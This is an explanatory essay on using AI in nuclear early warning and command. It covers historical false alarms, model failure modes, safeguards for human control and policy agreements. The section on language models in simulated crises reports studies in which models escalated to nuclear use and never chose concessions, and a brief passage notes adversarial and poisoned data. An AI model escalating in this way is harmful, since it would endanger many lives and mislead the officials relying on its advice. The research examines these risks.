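Developers can measure how often a warning model raises false alarms on ordinary days, but they can test its ability to detect attacks only with simulated ones. A detection rate of 99 percent would mean that the model recognized 99 percent of the simulated attacks, which may not resemble a real one.

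The problem is smaller for a tool with a narrower task, such as distinguishing a rocket from a sunlit cloud, because engineers can train it on real examples of both. Agahi notes that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack.

### High confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The programmers at Thule had not accounted for radar echoes from the moon, and a learned model can similarly fail on inputs unlike its training data. Its output may not reveal the problem, because many models must assign every input to one of a fixed set of categories.

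A simple model with two categories, missile and harmless object, shows how this happens. It adds up the evidence in a score *s*, which is zero when the evidence is evenly balanced, and turns the score into a probability:

probability of a missile = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

A model that uses the logistic function to estimate the probability that an object is a missile converts a score of 2 to 88 percent and a score of 10 to 99.995 percent. Suppose that faster objects in the training data were usually missiles, so the model raises the score as speed increases. An object whose apparent speed is far beyond anything in the training data will then get an extremely high score, and the model will assign it a higher probability of being a missile than it assigns to objects similar to those it was trained on.

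An enemy could cause such errors deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that specially prepared false data can cause deep neural networks, a powerful type of learned model, to make mistakes with high confidence. An attacker can also tamper with the training data so that a model learns false patterns. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, says in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that even small changes in the input can produce very different results.

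Wars produce unfamiliar data through new weapons, radio jamming and damaged sensors. A warning model could therefore perform well for years in peacetime and become less reliable in the crisis it was designed for.

### One score for several sources

In June 1980, officers recognized the false warning partly because SAC's display and the direct sensor feeds disagreed. A program that combines the evidence into a single score could hide this kind of disagreement.

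A program that averages the probability of attack from three sources will report 34 percent if each source gives 34 percent, and also if two give 2 percent and one gives 99 percent. Three uncertain sources are a reason to collect more data, while one confident alarm against two confident denials suggests that something is broken. An officer who sees only the average cannot tell which has happened. Real fusion software uses more sophisticated formulas, but a single number still cannot show both how likely an attack is and how much the sources disagree.

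A score would also have made the faulty chip harder to notice. Its stray 2s made the missile counts jump in a way that no real attack would. If the messages had carried a probability, the same fault could have turned 0.02 into 0.22, which might have looked like the effect of new evidence.

An officer who doubts a score will want to know what produced it. Knowing which checks were behind his warning helped Petrov question it. A large learned model has no such list of checks, because its calculation is spread over a huge number of internal values that usually have no simple meaning. Chapa told the same congressional hearing that investigators may find it difficult, even afterward, to reconstruct how a system reached its recommendation.

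In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig imagines the June 1980 alarm with an AI-generated assessment on the screen instead of missile counts. He points out that a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD's own staff did not know how the program had reached its assessment. He still suspects that AI differs from older technology only in degree, and that the design of the command network matters more.

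The history of the 427M supports him to some extent, since NORAD never fully explained the failure of November 1979 either. But after the June alarms, engineers identified a suspect chip and a badly designed message, and changed the message within weeks. If a learned model produced a wrong score, they might find nothing so specific to repair. Retraining could remove that error but introduce others.

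A person who approves a recommendation may therefore be unable to judge it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." The students in Skitka's study followed many wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges to check. An officer who saw only a fused score would have less to check a recommendation against.

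### Two sensors read by one model

A satellite detector and a radar rely on different physics, but a single model that interprets data from both could misinterpret both for the same reason. The model would be a shared cause of false alarms, like the computer in the earlier example of two sensor networks. In that example, a 5 percent overlap in false alarms made false agreement about 51 times as frequent. The table applies the same calculation to other degrees of overlap, again for sensors that each have a 1 in 1,000 probability of a false alarm.

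| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False agreement | Compared with independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 51 times as often |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times as often |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 times as often |

Even a small overlap in the causes of two sensors' false alarms removes most of the benefit of the second sensor. If the sensors are independent and both report missiles, the probability of a real attack is about 91 percent, using the chance of attack and the detection rate from the calculation for Petrov's alarm. If 5 percent of their false alarms share a cause, the probability is about 16 percent. An officer who does not know about the shared cause would still believe it was 91 percent.

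The 5 percent figure is hypothetical, and the real overlap would be hard to measure because joint false alarms are rare. Using a separate model for each sensor would help, but both models could still make the same mistake if developers had trained them on the same simulated attacks.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated the conflict, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

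Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more detailed test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

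The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took nuclear action, the other reduced its own level of force only a quarter of the time.

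GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when the scenario had no explicit deadline and won 75 percent when there was one. With a deadline, its median peak on the game's scale rose from near nuclear posturing to above a strategic nuclear threat. A model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline could therefore behave very differently under time pressure. However, Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenario's story may have caused part of the change.

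The games were artificial in ways that encouraged escalation. Payne used fictional states and clear conditions for victory, and a losing model had nothing else at stake. Some prompts included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader was unpredictable by design. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes giving language models control of nuclear decisions. He sees the games as a way to study crises, provided researchers first establish where models differ from people.

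Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much simpler test on a larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

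Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31 percent when models advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries threaten nuclear use more readily than others.

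The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same recommendation all five times for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once might be advised to make a nuclear threat and never learn that a second run would have produced a milder recommendation. The researchers used a setting that allows considerable randomness. A stricter setting would probably make the answers more consistent but would not make them better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

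This test offered only fixed answers, with no option to ask for more information or negotiate privately. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers. The test had no human comparison either, and its findings apply only to the model versions tested.

Nuclear use was rare in the benchmark and almost universal in Payne's games, partly because each game involved many decisions. The games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of a losing position and an opponent who keeps escalating. The benchmark is closer to the task of a military that uses models to draft options. Payne's games better illustrate the danger of relying on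 a model throughout a long crisis.

### The case for AI assistance

One argument for these tools is that officers on a night shift get tired and distracted, while software applies the same checks to every signal. The alarm of 3 June 1980, for example, came at 2:30 a.m. Students in Skitka's experiment also made more correct responses overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

Better filtering could also keep alarms from reaching people. Most of the routine conferences around 1980 concerned harmless events. Software like Northrop Grumman's could remove many false tracks and leave officers more time for doubtful ones, though it would reduce the practice that helped them recognize odd signals.

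Machine learning may be most useful for faster cross-checks. In June 1980, NORAD sent out missile counts that no sensor had reported, and a program monitoring the whole network could have detected the discrepancy within seconds. Simple software would have been enough, and NORAD installed such checks soon afterward. Machine learning could also detect strange patterns for which nobody had written a rule, such as those from a slowly failing sensor. It would be safest as an additional way to flag doubtful warnings, because officers could resolve a mistaken flag with a telephone call, whereas a mistaken confirmation could contribute to a launch. Too many flags, however, could lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

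Horowitz and colleagues think automation could also give leaders more time. In their model of inadvertent war, Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. If these times follow an exponential distribution, which fits their results, about 24 percent of alarms would remain unresolved after five minutes. If a tool reduced the average to a hypothetical one minute, the share would fall to 0.7 percent. This benefit would disappear if the faster answers were wrong.

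Faster analysis has not necessarily given military decision-makers more time to think. Mysyshyn said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and American commanders used Maven to strike targets at a very high rate. Missile warning is different because the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so every minute saved in checking could give the president another minute to decide. But a country could also use the saved time to make launch on warning more practical. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to accept risky automation most readily when they fear that their nuclear forces would not survive a first strike, which is also when launch on warning is most attractive.

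## Design measures and rules for human control

To reject a false warning, a person usually needs contrary evidence, time to examine it and the authority to act on it. Each measure below supplies at least one of these. The evidence for most of them comes from one or two historical cases and some laboratory work with students.

### Keeping false data out

The November 1979 alarm is the main argument for testing software on separate computers, a measure that cost NORAD $16 million. One-way links called data diodes can strengthen the separation by letting live sensor data reach the test site while preventing simulated data from flowing back. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* mentions a related proposal to let intelligence data reach nuclear command centers only through such links, with human operators.

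Keeping tests separate from the live warning system takes more work with machine learning, because developers keep retraining a model and have to test every version. Some tests also have to use the live communication lines, so a separate site cannot cover them. NORAD has published too little for outsiders to check how well its separate test site has worked.

Routine messages should not include a field for the number of missiles, because a fault could put a false number in it. The line test messages of June 1980 had such a field, and NORAD removed it within weeks at little cost. However, line tests no longer exercise the full attack message, so engineers have to test that format separately. A modern system that sent an attack probability of zero every few seconds to show that it was working would repeat the mistake.

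### Showing officers the evidence

The best-supported measure is to show raw sensor data beside the computer's assessment. This guards against errors in processing and display, and it let officers recognize the attacks of 1979 and 1980 as false within minutes. Its main drawback is the training it requires, since officers must stay able to read an infrared image or a radar track without the computer's help. They also have to check the data, which Skitka's students often failed to do with their gauges. SAC's rule after June 1980 was a stronger safeguard than an extra screen because it required the duty officer to compare the two sources before alerting the bombers.

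A display should also show each source's estimate separately, so that officers can see when the sources disagree. It could also show how far the current data differ from the examples used to train the model. Officers would have to interpret that difference carefully, because a real nuclear attack would be the most unfamiliar input. The evidence for these features is indirect. Disagreement between screens helped officers in June 1980, but the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not help Skitka's students. A caution is more likely to work if it appears rarely and gives a specific reason. The extra information also takes time to read.

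### Authority to reject a warning

Podvig wanted a checklist to include the option of reporting that the officer does not trust the system. This works only if a named officer has the authority to make that report and the other command posts immediately stop acting on the suspect output. NORAD's prompt formal statement on 6 June 1980 shows how this can shorten an alarm.

An officer might reject a true warning, and an enemy might provoke this by feeding the system strange data before an attack. Command posts therefore need an alternative, such as direct sensor feeds or a backup with different hardware and software. NORAD used such a backup after 6 June, even though its displays were less detailed.

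Another safeguard is to separate the people who assess an attack from those who respond to it. This addresses a weakness in earlier practice, when SAC could alert its bombers without waiting for NORAD's judgment. But the separation slows the response and depends on communication lines that an enemy would try to destroy. It also helps little if both groups rely on the same information, as the officers on the Vincennes did.

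### Practice and records

Officers who watch a reliable machine get little practice at overruling it. Trainers can put wrong scores into drills without warning, using equipment not connected to the live system. This takes staff time, and too many staged failures could teach officers to distrust a system that is usually right. The Navy's TADMUS program studied decisions under stress after the Vincennes incident, but the evidence that training corrects automation bias is mixed. Explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's research removed only part of the problem.

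Reporting near misses helps staff find a fault before it causes a serious alarm. NORAD kept no records of false computer data before June 1980, so nobody could tell whether failures were becoming more common. A useful report would include harmless errors and describe what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, since Dillon and Tinsley found that people are reassured by a lucky escape. Civil aviation has a confidential reporting system that protects most people who admit mistakes. Armed forces would find such a system harder to run, because reports of faults in a warning system would help an enemy. Petrov's reprimand over his logbook also shows why an officer might write down as little as possible.

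### Reversible steps and more time

The first response to a warning should protect the forces without committing them to an attack, as SAC's bomber alerts did in June 1980. Such reversible steps still use up fuel and crews' attention, and an adversary may see them as preparations for war. Missiles in silos have no equivalent step because they can only be held or launched.

More time to assess a warning makes almost every other measure more effective. Governments can gain time by detecting launches sooner, keeping their submarines away from each other's coasts, or relying on weapons that would survive an attack. Based on their model, Barrett and colleagues suggest that an agreement to keep submarines at a distance would considerably reduce the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, but each country would have to give up patrol areas and find a way to check that the other had done so.

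### An algorithm that argues against an attack

In a War on the Rocks article, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposed an algorithm designed to argue that an apparent attack is not happening. He thought existing computers already helped officers cope with too much information and too little time, but not with the fear of starting a war by mistake. He quoted the physicist Richard Garwin, who complained that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

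Sankaran cites Petrov and Perroots, who supplied the doubts missing from the warning system. He wanted developers to train the algorithm on past false alerts, so that it could test new ones quickly, and to have it use more than technical data. The idea is attractive because an officer under pressure may not think of an innocent explanation in time.

However, past alerts are a poor guide to the next one. An algorithm trained on every American false alarm before June 1980 would have seen examples caused by the moon, satellites and test tapes, but none caused by a faulty chip that wrote 2s. An enemy who knew how the algorithm worked could also make an attack resemble a past false alarm, for example by opening with five missiles.

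Nobody could properly measure the value of an algorithm that looks for innocent explanations of alarms, because developers could use only simulated attacks to estimate how often it would explain away a real one. Suppose it finds a convincing innocent explanation for 90 percent of false alarms. If it would also find one for 5 percent of real attacks, a convincing explanation should reduce the odds of an attack to one-eighteenth of their earlier value. If it would find one for 80 percent of real attacks, the odds should fall by only about a ninth. Operators might also find the algorithm easy to ignore if it produces only innocent explanations.

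A more modest program could list possible innocent causes of an alarm, such as the position of the moon, the angle of the sun, passing satellites and tests in progress, with the quickest check for each, and leave the conclusion to the officers. Such a list might have helped at Thule and Moorestown, where the cause was predictable but nobody had told the crew to expect it.

### From a first score to a decision

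In a hypothetical alert, a machine-learning model reads infrared images from one satellite and reports four missiles rising from a Russian missile field. A second satellite watches the same field, and radars could confirm an attack after about 15 minutes.

| Minute | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model gives the four objects a score of 97 percent | The test network cannot send this message, and routine messages have no missile count |
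| 1 | Displays show the score, the images, a score of 4 percent from the second satellite, and a note that the data are unlike the training examples | Raw data and visible disagreement |
| 2 | The response command sends bomber crews to their aircraft | Reversible first step |
| 3 | Assessment officers see that the bright points have not moved between scans | Practice at reading raw data |
| 4 | The senior assessment officer declares the model untrustworthy, and a notice replaces its score | Authority to reject the system |
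| 6 | The assessment center formally states that it sees no attack | Separate bodies |
| 15 | Radars find no missiles, and the crews stand down | Time for an independent check |
| Next day | Staff report the false alarm, and trainers add it to their drills | Near-miss reporting |

The crews stay beside their aircraft until the radar results arrive, because the officers might be wrong. This adds nine minutes of waiting but protects the bombers if the second satellite has failed and the missiles are real.

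The chance of an attack can be far lower than the model's score of 97 percent. If developers trained the model on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects, the score should multiply the odds of an attack by 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32. If the chance of an attack on that watch was 1 in 100,000 before the score, it is about 1 in 3,100 afterward. Even this estimate assumes that the model works as well on the new data as it did in training.

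The same alert would be harder to judge in a crisis. Suppose officers already put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, the second satellite is out of service, and clouds make the images unclear. The score raises their estimate to about 25 percent. They have no good reason to declare the model untrustworthy, and they cannot confirm the attack. The assessment center should then tell the president that the warning comes from one source and involves unfamiliar data.

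The president has to decide whether to wait for the radars. If they would detect a real attack 95 percent of the time, empty screens at minute 15 would reduce the chance that the attack is real from 25 percent to about 1.6 percent. The president could wait for the radar result and still have several minutes before an ICBM landed. With missiles from a nearby submarine, time might run out before then, and better displays would not help much.

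### What the rules on human control cover

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Most existing rules cover the decision to use force but not the information a person bases that decision on.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Covers the decision to use force | Covers the information behind it |
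|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Update due in September 2026 | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Only displays for weapon operators |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | Yes, for nuclear weapons | No |
| US defense authorization act for 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Very little |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Adopted, but not binding | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Yes, in general terms |
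| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Announced without details | Yes, for "major military actions" | Unclear |

#### American policy and law

The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but American policy had already gone further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision, and White House guidance of October 2024 repeated this for AI. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump replaced the national security memorandum to which that guidance belonged. Edwards writes that the new policy calls for reliable and controllable AI but also for faster adoption, and she mentions no rule about nuclear decisions.

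The defense authorization act for 2025 states that AI should not weaken the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Congress protected the steps that carry out a president's order more clearly than those that bring sensor data to the president. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills, one on human responsibility and one on preserving the skills of military personnel. The second is closer to Bainbridge's concern about operators losing their skills. Congress had passed neither bill by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

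Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, with displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements would apply to a system like Patriot but not to a warning model or planning tool that fires nothing, although either might shape the decision to use force more than the weapon's own software. Tan (2026) adds in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

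The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The 2023 wording may no longer be current. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the same report, covers a separate targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements could both be true, but people in the automation experiments did badly at monitoring.

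#### Agreements and United Nations votes

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that people should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional weapons. It is also vaguer, because a person who approves a recommendation in a few seconds still counts as involved.

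The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The UN General Assembly adopted the broadest text in December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. This wording covers systems that carry and process information, as well as the order to launch. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted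 against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. According to Pravda.Ru, the other three did not support it either, and the nuclear-armed states objected that vague language could restrict military development.

India, one of those three, told the UN's disarmament committee in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". But according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), it endorsed only the principle that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states thus accept the narrow rule much more readily than the broad one.

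Votes on other military AI show a similar pattern. In 2025, the Assembly approved a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States among the opponents. The United States was not one of the two countries that opposed a similar text in 2024, according to United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in 2025, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 for what appears to be the 2026 vote. Talks on such weapons in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks, a weak result that CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

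A rule about information could require separate software for each sensor, access to raw data, and records of every false alarm. Inspectors would find compliance hard to verify, because satellite images can show missile silos but not how a program combines evidence. Governments could still adopt such a rule for their own forces, since a false warning endangers the country that receives it as well as its rival.

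### Perimeter as the opposite design

Perimeter was the Soviet system for retaliating after a strike had killed the leadership. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched it on, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the link to the leadership was dead, authority to launch passed to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker.

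Accounts differ on how automated Perimeter was. Popular accounts call it a doomsday machine, and the paper's abstract counts it among automated launch systems, but in the sequence the paper describes, an officer still had to act. That officer would have had almost nothing to support a refusal. There would have been no superior to ask and probably no other source of information, so most of what had helped people reject false alarms would have been missing.

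A false satellite warning like Petrov's could not have triggered the system, because its sensors had to detect the physical effects of an explosion. But a terrorist bomb or nuclear accident, combined with a communications failure, might have triggered it.

The case for such a system is that an enemy has less reason to kill a country's leaders if retaliation will follow anyway. For the same reason, the leaders can wait when a warning is uncertain. Soviet secrecy weakened the first argument, because a system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, but it did not affect the second. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent based on AI, arguing that newer weapons leave leaders too little time to respond.

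### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more aggressive use of automation, in which a country hands the launch decision to a computer to make its threats believable. A leader may back down from a threat if carrying it out would bring retaliation, but a computer will carry it out unless it is programmed not to.

The surveys covered 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They read an ambiguous warning first, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The explicit threat had two versions, in which the weapon would be used either on Putin's decision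 or automatically. Members of the public read one version, while MPs read both in random order.

Explicit threats had some effect in all three surveys. In the first, the share of people who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | MPs |
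|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The first survey included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the second survey, which omitted this statement, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

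The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain about what a computer would do, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. The MPs also saw the two threats together, which could have encouraged them to respond differently to each.

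The surveys measured reactions to a story in which British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, a government might suspect a bluff, and its advisers would have time to argue. The results are therefore modest evidence that automation helps a country coerce others, and no evidence about how often such a system would fail. In the automated version, the computer would launch when sensors reported missiles or aircraft, before anyone had checked the report, whereas Perimeter required an explosion first.

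Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not a reason to build such systems and suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command. They also found that explicit threats made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to spend on defense. A leader might still accept that reaction, because the threat could work within days while a rival's rearmament would take years.
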